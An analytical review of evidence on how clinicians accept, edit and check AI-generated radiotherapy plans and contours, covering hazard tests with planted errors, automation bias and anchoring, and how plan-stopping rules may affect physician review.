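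The oncologists didn't know which plan the machine had made, so distrust of AI could have affected their choices only if they could sometimes guess. Perhaps they could, since plans copied from a small library might have a recognisable style. Or they may have become warier of anything unfamiliar in a plan, whatever its source, once a patient was going to receive it. A third possibility is that the human planners tried harder when they knew they were competing with a machine. The published accounts don't show which explanation mattered most.

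Whatever the cause, the study gives reason not to assume that clinicians always favour the machine's proposal. It also suggests that people may follow such proposals more readily in a simulation than in a clinic, so laboratory tests could overstate automation bias in practice.

Despite this reluctance, the hospital was using machine-generated plans for most of its prostate cancer patients by the time the study appeared. Ale Berlin, a radiation oncologist on the team, said that building the software took about six months and getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years. The staff kept refining the system, asked oncologists for feedback and showed them how well the plans were doing. UHN discloses that McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from RaySearch, a planning software company, for related technology.

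Later evidence is mixed. Derek Tsang, at the same hospital network, led a prospective study of children and adults with brain tumours. It compared one machine-assisted plan for each patient with one or two manual plans. Clinicians found 94% of the machine-assisted plans and 93% of the manual plans acceptable, according to the review *Recent trends of artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*. But Joseph Harms, in an article by Cardenas and colleagues, cites this work among several prospective studies in which physicians' preference for AI plans fell by several percentage points between testing and clinical use. That would repeat the Toronto result on a smaller scale.

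Hansen's older study is the clearest exception. Its 30 patients were also real, yet clinicians chose the automated plan for 29 of them. The automated plans lowered organ doses by 0.5 to 6.5 Gy without reducing target coverage, which may have made the choice easier. If so, real stakes matter most when two plans are close and the decision depends on preference.

### Edits to plans that already passed

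Clinicians can also approve a plan after changing it. The Catharina hospital in Eindhoven, which uses AI to draft breast cancer plans, has published two studies relevant to how useful those changes are.

*Evaluation of a clinically introduced deep learning model for radiotherapy treatment planning* (Bakx, van der Sangen and colleagues, 2023) followed a deep learning planning model after its introduction in the clinic. Of 50 AI plans, 37 (74%) met all the clinical goals without adjustment, as Cardenas and colleagues report. Small manual changes raised the share to 86%. Dosimetrists also adjusted 35% of the plans that had already met every goal, or about 13 of the 37.

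Those 13 or so plans are hard to interpret. Some of the edits may have improved the plan by lowering an organ dose that was within its limit but higher than necessary. Others may only have brought the plan closer to what a particular dosimetrist was used to.

van Acht, Ciobotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy*, went further and estimated what the edits were worth. They took 101 past patients and compared the plans that clinicians had finally approved with AI plans that had received less human correction, or none. Besides checking six clinical goals, they used mathematical models to estimate the probability of controlling the tumour and of harming the heart or lungs.

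| What people had corrected | Plans that met all six goals | Plans with an estimated chance of tumour control below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 23% |
| The target contour only | 60% | 0% |
| All contours | 59% | 0% |
| All contours, and then the plan itself | 88% | 1% |

Editing the plan itself had the largest effect on the goals, raising the share of plans that met all six from 59% to 88%, but it made almost no difference to the estimated outcomes. One goal was a mean target dose of no more than 40.45 Gy. The typical AI plan had a mean of 40.4 Gy, so a plan could miss the goal by a few hundredths of a gray. Van Acht and colleagues write that staff worked to reach goals even when a plan was that close.

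Correcting the target contour mattered far more than the staff's corrections to the organ contours, which had no clinically relevant effect in any patient. Without the target correction, the estimated chance of tumour control was below 95% in 23 of every 100 patients, because the software had aimed the dose at the wrong outline.

This is fairly good evidence that, for simple breast cases, much of the fine-tuning adds work without adding benefit. It doesn't show that clinicians can ignore the dose. The models wrongly assume that tumour cells are evenly spread through the breast, and the researchers did not ask oncologists to reassess the plans. When approving a plan, clinicians also consider things that dose metrics don't record, such as the patient's age and medical history. Even among the approved plans, 12% missed at least one goal.

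Harder cases seem to benefit more from human refinement. Baroudi and colleagues describe a comparison of knowledge-based plans before and after a person refined them. Refinement made no significant difference to organ doses in prostate and lung cancer, but reduced them by a clinically relevant amount in head and neck cancer, where many organs lie close to the target. Harms reports that, at a hospital where he used to work, knowledge-based plans were about as good as manual ones when planners left them alone and better overall when planners intervened during the optimisation.

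### Should people intervene less?

Cardenas and Harms disagree about what the Eindhoven figures mean. Cardenas thinks a system should achieve what these figures show, with 74% of plans passing untouched, and that further adjustments to passing plans mostly create rework and variation. Harms thinks those adjustments reflect a qualitative judgement that numerical goals leave out and a hands-off system would lose. Based on later evidence from the same hospital, Cardenas is probably right about routine breast cases, but the head and neck results favour Harms.

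Cardenas argues that plan quality depends too much on the planner, citing a study in which seven planners each planned treatment for 15 prostate patients, with and without help from a knowledge-based model. The model roughly halved the spread in plan quality. Harms replies that reducing variation doesn't require minimal intervention. He thinks an automated system should raise the minimum plan quality without limiting how good a plan can be. His example is a lung cancer patient who also has interstitial lung disease, which scars the lungs. A planner would want to protect the healthy lung more than usual, and a system built to run without people may offer no practical way to request that. The prostate study arguably also supports Harms, because its planners used the model as an aid and still made the plans themselves.

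Cardenas also cites staff shortages and time savings. In a US survey, about 11% of posts in both radiation therapy and dosimetry were vacant. One group cut the average optimisation time for lung plans by 77%, and more than three-quarters of its automated plans needed no further tuning. Harms doesn't dispute the savings, but replies that a clinic can have them and still keep planners involved.

Harms and Cardenas draw opposite lessons from a survey of dosimetrists, 62% of whom said that automated plans were less useful because they were difficult to modify. Harms blames designers who leave planners out, arguing that staff who can't easily change a plan throw it away and start again. Cardenas answers that a system has already failed if people often need to change its plans, and that developers should make the first version better and provide a quick way to edit the few plans that an automatic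 check has flagged.

Harms worries about responsibility too. He has seen staff blame the algorithm for mistakes in AI-drawn contours, which fits his view that people check a plan more carefully when they have worked on it. Cardenas replies that automation would leave clinicians more time for the final review. But he warns that automation without proper testing and oversight only spreads mistakes faster, so he would require explicit acceptance criteria, automatic checks for unusual plans, staff training in how the system fails, and continued monitoring.

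Harms objects that few studies have followed AI planning into clinical use. Cardenas calls this objection increasingly dated and cites Hansen and Olanrewaju. Both studies measured whether clinicians liked the plans, but only Hansen's clinicians were choosing plans for patients they were about to treat. Harms and Cardenas disagree most about whether people who help make an automated plan notice more of its faults than people who only review it, and neither cites an experiment on this question.

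## Which errors do reviewers catch in automated plans?

In a hazard test, researchers plant known errors in plans and count how many the reviewers find. A team at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston has published three of these tests on its own system, the Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA), which it is building mainly for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. The user uploads a CT scan and enters the prescription and other instructions, and the software draws the contours and makes the plan.

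### What physics review finds in ordinary plans

Physicists miss many errors in plans of any kind. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, put 17 errors into six mock patient charts and asked eight physicists to review them as they normally would. Most of the physicists reviewed each chart, which gave 113 chances to catch an error. They caught the error in 67% of these cases (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%).

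Detection rates varied widely around that average. When the planned dose differed from the prescribed dose, reviewers caught it 92% of the time. When the isocentre (the point around which the machine rotates) was wrong, they caught it 93% of the time if the error was in the reference image for positioning the patient, but only 38% of the time if it was in the planning system itself. No reviewer noticed when a plan used the wrong CT scan, but so few reviews tested this that the true detection rate could be as high as 39%.

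Detection rates look worse in records from real clinics. *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (Gopan, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) covers three years of potentially serious near misses at one institution. Physicists caught 47 (38%) of the 125 errors that reached physics review and were detectable there.

In *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes*, Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues (2022) found a similar spread at Northwell Health in New York. The physicist's check before treatment caught 14 of 16 plans for the wrong side of the body, but only 12 of 21 omitted treatment devices and 10 of 32 wrong beam settings.

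Neither incident logs nor simulations give the true rate at which reviewers catch errors. Incident logs leave out errors that nobody noticed, which makes review look better than it is. They probably also leave out many errors that a physicist corrected without filing a report, which makes review look worse. In a simulation, reviewers may look harder than usual because they suspect a test.

Another common figure, 63%, is the share of incidents that physics review could have caught in *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)* (2012). Ford and colleagues took incidents from two academic clinics and worked out which of 15 standard checks could have caught each one. No other single check reached 50%, but seven checks together could have caught 97%. These figures are upper limits because they assume that each check catches every incident it could. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with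 standard plan document and checklist* (2020) states this assumption, putting a physics check at 60% "even assuming perfect performance". The case for several layers of review is strong, but a clinic shouldn't expect its own layers to catch 97% of errors.

### Errors in automated plans, with and without a checklist

Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, tested physics review of RPA plans for cervical, chest wall, and head and neck cancers. Eight physicists, each with at least two years' clinical experience, reviewed ten plans in their usual way. Five of the plans contained a planted error. After a two-week break, they used a 90-item checklist to review ten new plans with similar errors.

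Physicists found 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it. Nealon and colleagues give detection rates for the two errors that were hardest to detect, so we can work out where the improvement came from. The counts below assume that each physicist saw each type of error once per round.

| Planted error | Found without checklist | Found with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Dose scaled too high or too low | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
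| Treated target doesn't match the prescription | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Wrong side, isocentre or reference point | 21 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Total | 27 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

By these figures, the whole improvement came from errors in the dose and the target. The physicists already found most of the misplaced points and wrong-side errors, which the RPA's printed report displays clearly. Surprisingly, only two of eight noticed a wrongly scaled dose, although reviewers of the mock charts almost always noticed a planned dose that differed from the prescription. The two errors may have looked different on screen. Perhaps two numbers didn't match in the mock charts, whereas a badly scaled plan can have the right prescription and still deliver too much or too little dose.

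The checklist may account for only part of the improvement. Every physicist used it in the second round, after reviewing ten plans with the RPA's reports. That practice alone could have raised the score, though the researchers hadn't yet told the physicists which errors they had missed.

A second experiment avoided that problem by randomly assigning senior physics residents to review ten plans with or without a shorter, 18-item checklist. The eight residents without it found 21 of 40 errors (53%), and the six with it found 21 of 30 (70%). This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The groups were unequal because some people in the checklist group dropped out. If the less diligent ones left, the rest would have scored well even without the checklist.

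The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. Twenty-one errors among eight residents gives a mean of 2.6, but the paper reports 2.9, which would require 23 errors. With 23, the gap between the groups would shrink from 17.5 to 12.5 percentage points.

None of the eight residents without a checklist found the mismatch between target and prescription, and only one of the six with a checklist did. Nealon and colleagues attribute this to inexperience, since a target that consists of lymph node regions is hard to judge by eye. A planning loop would also miss this error, because it takes the target as given.

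Nealon and colleagues compare their checklist results with the earlier figures of 67% and 63%, and conclude that errors in RPA plans are easy to see. The comparison is unsound because the 63% was not a detection rate and the physicists who scored 67% were looking for different errors. It is fairer to compare the 68% detected without the checklist with the 67% detected in the mock charts. These rates suggest no obvious advantage or disadvantage for automated plans, but the errors, the reviewers and their training all differed.

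### Errors at the approval steps

Some errors enter before the software starts planning. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) tested three points at which a person has to approve the RPA's inputs. The participants thought they were assessing how easy the software was to use, and nobody had told them that the cases might contain errors.

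Five radiation therapists each checked 15 CT scans, three of which had a fault, such as an image that cut off part of the patient. Four therapists caught all three. The fifth named every fault aloud and explained the danger, but was distracted by something in the room and approved all the scans.

Four radiation oncology residents compared ten treatment requests with the patients' prescriptions. All four noticed a wrong dose, but two missed a wrong choice of lymph nodes, which the form displayed in a dense list. The researchers then rearranged the form to show the left and right sides of the neck separately. Five other residents used the new form, and all of them caught both errors. The groups were tiny, but the results suggest that a clearer display may help reviewers catch errors they would otherwise miss.

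In the contour check, the first physicist reviewed ten sets of contours and found one of two errors. During that session, a software bug marked contours as unedited even though the researchers had deleted several slices. They fixed the bug and started again with the remaining physicists, who each reviewed five sets. One set, for a patient with cervical cancer, was missing ten slices of the target. Anyone scrolling through the scan could see the gap, but none of the physicists reported it.

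This step was a poor safeguard for several reasons. The physicists had to upload each file and match the structure names before they could approve anything, and many saw the approval as a formality that moved the case along. They were reading a long PDF instead of using their planning system, and checking targets wasn't normally their job. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average, and the first physicist, who had missed one of two errors, rated theirs at 5.

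### The wrong margin

In the 2026 hazard test, Court and colleagues made 20 prostate plans with a prototype of the RPA and entered wrong instructions for five of them. Two plans had a prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy, and four had a uniform 3 mm PTV margin, so one plan had both errors. Five physicists from the same institution, with three months to ten years of experience, reviewed the plans. They had the planning directive and each patient's intended prescription, but not the form with the entered instructions. As in an ordinary clinic, they were to assume that a physician had already reviewed every plan.

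The plans with the small margin met their target goals only in the wrongly drawn PTV. In the correct PTV, the median D98 for the prostate was 0.8 Gy too low. For the pelvic lymph nodes, it fell from 44.9 to 41.8 Gy, almost 3 Gy below the minimum of 44.65 Gy. A planning loop can't detect this shortfall because it evaluates its goals on whatever outline it receives. More rounds of optimisation would only fit the dose more closely to the wrong outline.

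The physicists caught most of the wrong prescriptions, and none of them questioned a correct one. Four of the five found the wrong prescription in the first ten plans, and three found the error in the second ten. The paper's list of cases shows one wrong prescription in each group, which makes the detection rate 7 of 10, or 70%. (According to the text, the second group had two, which would make the rate 10 of 15, or 67%, if the three physicists found both.) The paper's reported rate of 80% matches only the first group.

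Two physicists never commented on a margin, so they missed all four wrong ones. The other three caught every wrong margin but also objected to many correct ones. Their specificity, the share of correct plans they left alone, was 63%, 31% and 13%. The table shows these percentages as counts.

| Reviewer | Wrong margins caught | Correct margins flagged as wrong | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
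| Physicist A | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 40% |
| Physicist B | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 27% |
| Physicist C | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 22% |
| Physicists D and E (each) | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 | – |

Catching every error is weak evidence of skill when a reviewer flags nearly every plan. Physicist C flagged 18 of the 20 plans, and picking 18 at random would catch all four wrong margins 63% of the time. Physicist A flagged only ten, and picking ten at random would catch all four about 4% of the time. Only A's results are good evidence that a physicist could tell a wrong margin from a right one.

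The wrong margin is hard to catch partly for geometric reasons. Two of the three physicists measured the margin on screen with a ruler tool, which is awkward because a margin surrounds the target in three dimensions. The other redrew it in RayStation, the planning system used for the review. The RPA had drawn its margins with different software, and two programs can expand the same outline slightly differently. Court and colleagues suggest that programs can reasonably be expected to agree to within a millimetre. Towards the rectum, the directive's margin is 4 mm and the wrong one was 3 mm, so the error there is no larger than the normal disagreement between programs. In the other directions the error is 3 mm, which should be easier to see.

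The researchers tried two ways of making the error more visible. One was to end the name of each PTV in the second group of ten plans with "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin". The two physicists who had ignored margins still ignored them. Among the other three, false alarms fell from 18 of 24 to 13 of 24, which could reflect the labels, practice or chance. Court and colleagues conclude that the labels didn't help, and think the reviewers paid little attention to them because people don't expect to find margin information in a structure's name.

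The physicists then reviewed the first ten plans again, with an extra outline 5 mm outside each CTV for comparison. A correct prostate PTV should extend 1 mm beyond that line in most directions and fall 1 mm short of it at the back. A 3 mm PTV should lie inside the line on all sides. Specificity didn't improve. One physicist who had previously ignored margins began to flag them, but only after learning that margins were at issue.

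These reviewers read the plans carefully enough to comment on contour quality, unmet dose limits, unmarked fiducials (small markers implanted in the prostate) and a hip implant with uncorrected density. Court and colleagues deliberately withheld the request form and the RPA's written report, either of which would have shown the margin as a number, because they think many reviewers never read such documents. Physicists who do read them would probably catch the error more often. The group now favours preventing the error at entry, for example with default margins.

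### False alarms when errors are rare

Between a fifth and a half of the cases in these tests contained an error, so errors appeared much more often than in real plans. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM, 2024) notes in a report on training with simulated errors that a physicist may check several plans before encountering a significant problem.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose one plan in 100 has a wrong margin. Physicist A, who flagged 6 of 16 correct plans, would raise about 37 false alarms for every error caught, and Physicist C would raise about 87. Colleagues investigating these alarms would soon stop taking them seriously. A reviewer might also stop checking margins after learning that the check almost never finds anything.

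Automated checkers can also raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tests language models on medical physics calculations, including whether they can spot a colleague's mistake from the final result alone. At the models' measured error rates, if 1% of results were wrong, at most 9% of alarms on that task would point to a real mistake.

Errors that seem rare can also be going unrecorded. Fewer than 15 of the 1,599 incidents that Riegel and colleagues examined involved an improper PTV margin, although a national task group had ranked this among the ten riskiest failures in planning. Riegel and colleagues think their hospital's daily meetings, where staff review contours and prescriptions before planning starts, corrected most margin errors without anyone reporting them. They may be right, but given the two physicists who never looked at margins, it is also possible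 that some wrong margins reach treatment and nobody finds out.

### Physicians and hand-made plans

Most of the reviewers in the RPA tests were physicists. The only doctors were the residents, who checked treatment requests, not finished plans. So these studies provide almost no evidence about how often the oncologist who approves an automated plan would notice that it is wrong.

The closest evidence comes from chart rounds, weekly meetings at which physicians review each other's plans. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) slipped plans with simulated errors into these meetings. The physicians caught 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems. The study wasn't about automation, and reviewing a colleague's plan in a group is a different task from being the doctor who must approve it.

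*Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review* (Chera, Potters and Marks, 2020), an editorial on the study, reports that the group spent an average of 75 seconds on each case. It caught 75% of the errors in the first half-hour and 25% in the last. The detection rate rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the next four, as more of the senior physicians learned that a study was under way. People who expect planted errors probably look harder for them, which is a reason to treat hazard test results as optimistic.

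None of the faults planted in the RPA tests was the kind a lenient stopping rule would produce: a plan that meets every goal but could easily have been better. Riegel and colleagues' log contained 22 reports of a similar problem, suboptimal plans, and the physics review meant to catch them caught seven. The log doesn't show how many of those plans had met their goals, or whether software had made any of them.

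The tests also had no comparison group of hand-made plans with the same errors, so they measure how well reviewers detect errors but can't show automation bias. Two of five physicists did not check the margins in RPA plans, but this may be ordinary practice. Court and colleagues say the proportion who did check is in line with an earlier survey of physicists in the US and Canada. If so, many physicists would also miss a wrong margin in a colleague's plan, and automation isn't why these two overlooked the margins.

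After the contour test, several physicists said they hadn't felt comfortable questioning the RPA's output, which may be a sign of deference. But they said the same about the physicians' clinical judgement, so they might have kept just as quiet about a contour a doctor had drawn.

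## Does the machine's proposal sway the radiotherapy reviewer?

The strongest evidence that a machine's proposal sways radiotherapy staff comes from studies of contours, not dose plans. Researchers have given physicians different draft contours for the same patient and measured how much the draft affected the corrected version. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on finished dose plans, so any conclusion about plan review has to be inferred from the contour studies.

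### Correcting a misplaced target

Because the bladder changes shape as it fills, software used in online adaptive radiotherapy for bladder cancer transfers the target outline to each new scan, and a physician corrects the result. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) tested whether the physician's corrected outline depends on the software's draft.

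The researchers, at University Hospital Essen in Germany, took ten past treatment sessions and used three methods to transfer the target outline between two scans from the same session. Two were algorithms that warped the outline to fit the new scan, guided by AI-drawn outlines of the bladder and rectum. The third copied the outline unchanged. Thirteen physicians corrected the drafts over three sittings, with up to 100 minutes for each set of ten cases. Each physician reviewed all three drafts of every case, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each draft.

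To measure the errors, the researchers needed to know where the target really was. They chose 13 small patches of its surface where the two warping algorithms differed by more than 5 mm. Each patch lay near a landmark, such as the pubic bone or a calcification in the prostate, so they could line up the scans there and copy the correct outline across for that patch.

Thirteen physicians each corrected a pair of draft outlines for each of 13 patches, giving 169 pairs. In 151 pairs (89%), the draft that started further from the truth was still the further of the two after correction. Physicians made the larger correction to the worse draft in 119 pairs, so they had noticed some difference, but they usually didn't move it far enough.

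The 89% doesn't show how much error remained. A physician who removed nine-tenths of every error would turn errors of 10 mm and 4 mm into 1 mm and 0.4 mm, and the worse draft would still come out worse. The regression result is more informative:

error after correction ≈ 0.70 × error before correction

On average, physicians removed about 30% of the error, so a draft that was 10 mm out ended up about 7 mm out. The best physician removed 57%, and one removed none. The abstract of *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* gives an average correction of between 16% and 50%. Physicians with more than two years' contouring experience removed 12 to 13 percentage points more than those with less.

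When the researchers merged the 13 physicians' outlines into a consensus, it kept about 62% of the draft's error, which wasn't significantly better than the individual result. A consensus cancels out mistakes that people make independently, but these physicians had all started from the same draft outline and corrected it too little, so their errors ran in the same direction.

The remaining errors could affect treatment. With a 3 mm margin around the target, the consensus outlines left 23% of the test areas with an effective dose below 95%, and it took a 7 mm margin to reduce that to 8%. But these areas were small, typically 1.4% of the target, and the researchers had chosen them because the algorithms disagreed there. If the errors fall in different places from day to day, much of the underdose will even out over a course of treatment.

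### Bias, anchoring or an unclear scan?

The Essen study is good evidence that the draft changed the result, since the same physicians saw the same scans and only the draft differed. Guberina and colleagues call this automation bias, but the design can't distinguish that from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to any starting value, whoever supplied it. A draft by a junior colleague might have had the same effect, but the study included no human drafts. Nobody drew the target from scratch either.

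Experiments in other fields have begun to separate these explanations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, records each expert's own estimate before showing the AI's. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a diagnosis experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person.

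Unclear images are another possible explanation. They can't by themselves account for the difference between drafts, because the scans were the same, but they could explain why physicians corrected so little. Suppose a physician has two estimates of where the target's edge lies: the draft, with a typical error of σ_d, and their own reading of the scan, with a typical error of σ_r. If the two errors are independent and neither estimate is systematically off, the most accurate compromise gives the draft a weight of

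w = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_d²)

Keeping 70% of the draft's error corresponds to giving the draft a weight of 0.7, which would be right if the physician's own reading were about 1.5 times as uncertain as the draft.

This may be a fair judgement for most of the target's surface, where the two algorithms typically differed by only 1.8 mm. In the test patches they typically differed by about 7 mm, so at least one draft had to be substantially wrong, and nobody had told the physicians which patches these were. Physicians who reasonably rely on a tool that is usually right will look biased if researchers test them only where the tool is wrong. Still, all 13 physicians saw the same scans and some corrected far more than others, so poor images are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

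### How agreement can rise without accuracy

In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists, each with over ten years' experience, outlined the prostate and nearby organs from scratch for 15 patients. Two months later, they corrected outlines that a commercial AI tool had drawn for the same patients.

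The researchers compared outlines with the Dice coefficient, which measures how much two volumes A and B overlap:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The overlap score is 1 if two volumes are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. By this measure, the AI made the two oncologists much more consistent. Their score rose from 0.78 for hand-drawn targets to 0.89 for corrected AI targets, and from 0.76 to 0.90 for the rectum.

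The researchers assessed accuracy separately, adding ten more patients. A panel of three specialists drew a consensus outline for each patient, and the researchers compared all the other outlines with it.

| Overlap with the consensus (Dice) | Target | Rectum |
|---|---|---|
| AI outline, uncorrected | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| First oncologist, correcting the AI | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| First oncologist, by hand | 0.85 | 0.84 |
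| Second oncologist, correcting the AI | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Second oncologist, by hand | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Both oncologists outlined the target slightly less accurately when they started from the AI's outline than when they worked manually. Their corrections raised the AI's overlap score by about two-thirds of the difference between it and their manual score. On the rectum, the first oncologist did slightly worse with the AI and the second did equally well. For the bladder and the femoral heads, which have clearer edges, corrected AI outlines were about as good as manual ones or slightly better.

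A little algebra shows how two people can agree more and be less accurate. Suppose the AI's line is a millimetres from the true edge and a physician would have drawn it m millimetres away. If the physician keeps 70% of the AI's position, as in Essen, the corrected line is at

x = 0.7a + 0.3m

When two physicians start from the same draft, the gap between their lines is 0.3(m₁ − m₂). This gap doesn't depend on the AI's error, so their agreement improves by the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong.

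Suppose two reviewers drawing by hand would place an edge 3 mm too far out and 3 mm too far in, a disagreement of 6 mm. If they instead correct an AI line that is 5 mm too far out, their corrected lines might be 4.4 mm and 2.6 mm too far out. They would then disagree by only 1.8 mm, but their average error would rise from 3 mm to 3.5 mm.

Most of the research measures agreement between clinicians. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (Darby, Kilgour and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies in which clinicians edited machine-drawn contours. Nearly all found that agreement improved, but according to the review, this doesn't guarantee accuracy. The review also found that only Arjmandi and colleagues had explicitly assessed automation bias.

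Some of the gains in the review are suspiciously large. In a study by Pang and colleagues, the overlap score for the left brachial plexus, a bundle of nerves that is hard to see on CT, rose from 0.33 to 0.89 when clinicians edited a machine's outline. The score probably rose because most of them left most of the draft alone, not because they had become that much better at seeing the nerves.

Arjmandi and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation, that the oncologists saw the remaining errors and judged them too small to matter. This has some support, because the new plans they made from each set of outlines all met the clinic's dose goals. However, they apparently scored each plan on the outline it was made for, and a plan can pass on the wrong outline, as the plans with the 3 mm margin did in the hazard test by Court and colleagues. A stronger test would be to make a plan from the corrected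 AI outline and score it on the consensus outline.

In their breast cancer study, Van Acht and colleagues scored every plan on contours that clinicians had approved, but those contours had started as AI drafts. If the clinicians left part of an error in a draft uncorrected, the comparison couldn't reveal it.

The prostate study was limited to two oncologists, one hospital and one AI tool. Manual contouring always came first, so the oncologists may have changed their habits or put in less effort by the second phase. The researchers also didn't record how long the oncologists took, which might have shown whether they were trading accuracy for speed.

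### Less editing over time

Both experiments tested physicians over a few months at most. In *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues instead followed routine work at a cancer centre in Cyprus. They tracked how much four radiographers changed AI-drawn organ contours for more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024. They measured the similarity between the AI's contour and the one the clinic finally used, so a higher score means less editing.

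For 13 of 14 structures, staff edited less in routine use than the clinic had when it first evaluated the software. For the brain, only one of the four radiographers still made similar corrections. In July 2024, the researchers showed the staff these results. Over the next ten days, one radiographer changed the contours much more than before, as shown by a fall in their average similarity score from 0.95 to 0.66.

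Doolan and colleagues interpret the decline in editing as a sign of automation bias and the change after feedback as a reduction in that bias. Both interpretations are plausible, but the study measured only how much people edited, not whether the contours were right. Staff may have learned which corrections weren't worth making. In the breast study by van Acht and colleagues, corrections to organ contours made no clinically relevant difference, so making fewer would have been sensible. A radiographer who has just heard that they edit too little may also start to edit too much. The pilot does show that a single presentation can change how much staff check.

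### Advice about the dose

The closest experiment on dose concerns the prescription rather than the plan. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) asked physicians and residents at two US centres to choose the dose per session for the rest of a patient's treatment. They decided first on their own, then again after seeing an AI recommendation and estimates of tumour control and side effects at different doses.

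Nine clinicians judged eight lung cancer cases, and eight clinicians judged nine liver cancer cases. They changed 57% of their lung decisions and 47% of their liver decisions, mostly towards the AI's recommendation. Agreement between clinicians rose in both groups, though it remained low.

The AI's influence varied between clinicians and between cases. Two clinicians changed none of their lung decisions. One of them, citing trials in which higher doses had brought no benefit, wrote that "it's hard to have any confidence in these recommendations". In a liver case, however, the same clinician lowered the dose from 7 to 4 Gy per session when the AI recommended 4.2.

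Niraula and colleagues found a clear correlation between how far the AI's dose was from a clinician's first choice and how far the clinician then moved. This correlation probably overstates the AI's influence. An unusually high first dose is likely to be above the AI's, and the clinician is also likely to lower it on a second look, even without advice. The study had no comparison group that chose a dose twice without seeing the AI's proposal.

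The researchers saw no evidence of over-reliance, but they could hardly have found any, because nobody knew the right dose for these patients and the researchers hadn't deliberately included any bad advice. The clinicians who moved towards the AI's proposal may have been misled, or they may have learned something useful from the outcome estimates.

### From contours to finished plans

These studies make it plausible that a finished dose plan also makes the reviewer more likely to accept it. If so, the stopping rule matters for review as well as for plan quality, because it also determines how finished the plan looks. Stopping at a limit or a tolerance could weaken physician review in at least three ways, all of which are inferences.

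A list of passed goals works as advice. When a report marks every goal as met, it implies that nothing needs to change, so the physician needs a reason to disagree. The stopping rule has already guaranteed most of those passes, so they add little information, but a busy reviewer may still treat them as independent support. Reviewers can also apply the same test as the planning loop. The oncologists in the lung cancer study by Nemoto and colleagues judged a plan acceptable if it met every dose limit, a check that a planning loop could have made without them.

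Goals may also direct attention to the wrong place. In Eindhoven, staff worked to fix plans that missed a goal by a few hundredths of a gray. A plan that passes by the same amount shows no failure, even if an organ dose could easily be several gray lower. A tolerance band would extend this effect to plans slightly over the limit if the report simply marks them as "met".

A reviewer who is shown a single finished plan also doesn't see the alternatives. Physicians can compare a contour with the anatomy on the scan, and even so the Essen physicians removed less than a third of the error. Nothing on the screen shows that an organ dose is higher than necessary. The proposal could therefore sway reviewers more on dose than on contours.

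*Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* gives a small example of how a second plan can change a physician's mind. In this pilot, physicians used software that let them explore trade-offs between treating the tumour and sparing the organs. They later compared their chosen plan with the clinic's usual one, without knowing which was which. In one brain tumour case, the physician then wanted to find a plan halfway between the two.

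But giving physicians more choice didn't reliably produce plans they liked better. They preferred the clinic's plan in 12 of 22 cases and their own in five, mostly by a slight margin. A physician who hadn't been involved in the planning reviewed the ten prostate cases and preferred the physicians' plans in five and the clinic's in three.

Finally, a long run of good plans may lower vigilance. The decline in editing in Cyprus fits this, though it has other explanations. King's College London's *Healthcare professionals welcome AI in cancer treatment* describes an interview study in which staff stressed that AI could make basic mistakes, which reinforced the need for human judgement. A loop that runs until every goal passes removes many of the plans that would remind reviewers of this. In the SAGE logs, a reviewer would have seen a failed goal in only about one run in ten. The remaining faults,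 such as a wrong margin or an organ dose that could have been lower, are also harder to see.

### Why plans may be different

The effect is probably weaker in plan review because dose goals are explicit. A physician can compare 27 Gy with a limit of 26 Gy without having to judge where a blurred edge lies. This helps the physician catch a plan that misses its goals, but it helps much less when the goals are too easy to meet.

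Yet physicians can spot such plans. In *Knowledge‐based planning for the radiation therapy treatment plan quality assurance*, 25 head and neck plans met their dose limits, but planners hadn't refined them and no physician had reviewed them. A prediction model identified 45 structures with a higher dose than necessary, and physicians also identified 40 of them. This is the best evidence that reviewers still find faults in plans that meet their goals. However, people had made these plans by hand, and their rough state may have made the faults easier to notice. The Eindhoven dosimetrists edited AI plans that had already passed, which likewise suggests that automation doesn't always stop people from looking for improvements.

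The physician can also send a plan back with a short request for revision instead of redoing it, whereas correcting a contour means working slice by slice. In the SAGE study, a single written request improved the plans. If a revision takes minutes, physicians may ask for one more readily than they would ask a human planner to spend another hour, but they first have to suspect that a better plan exists.

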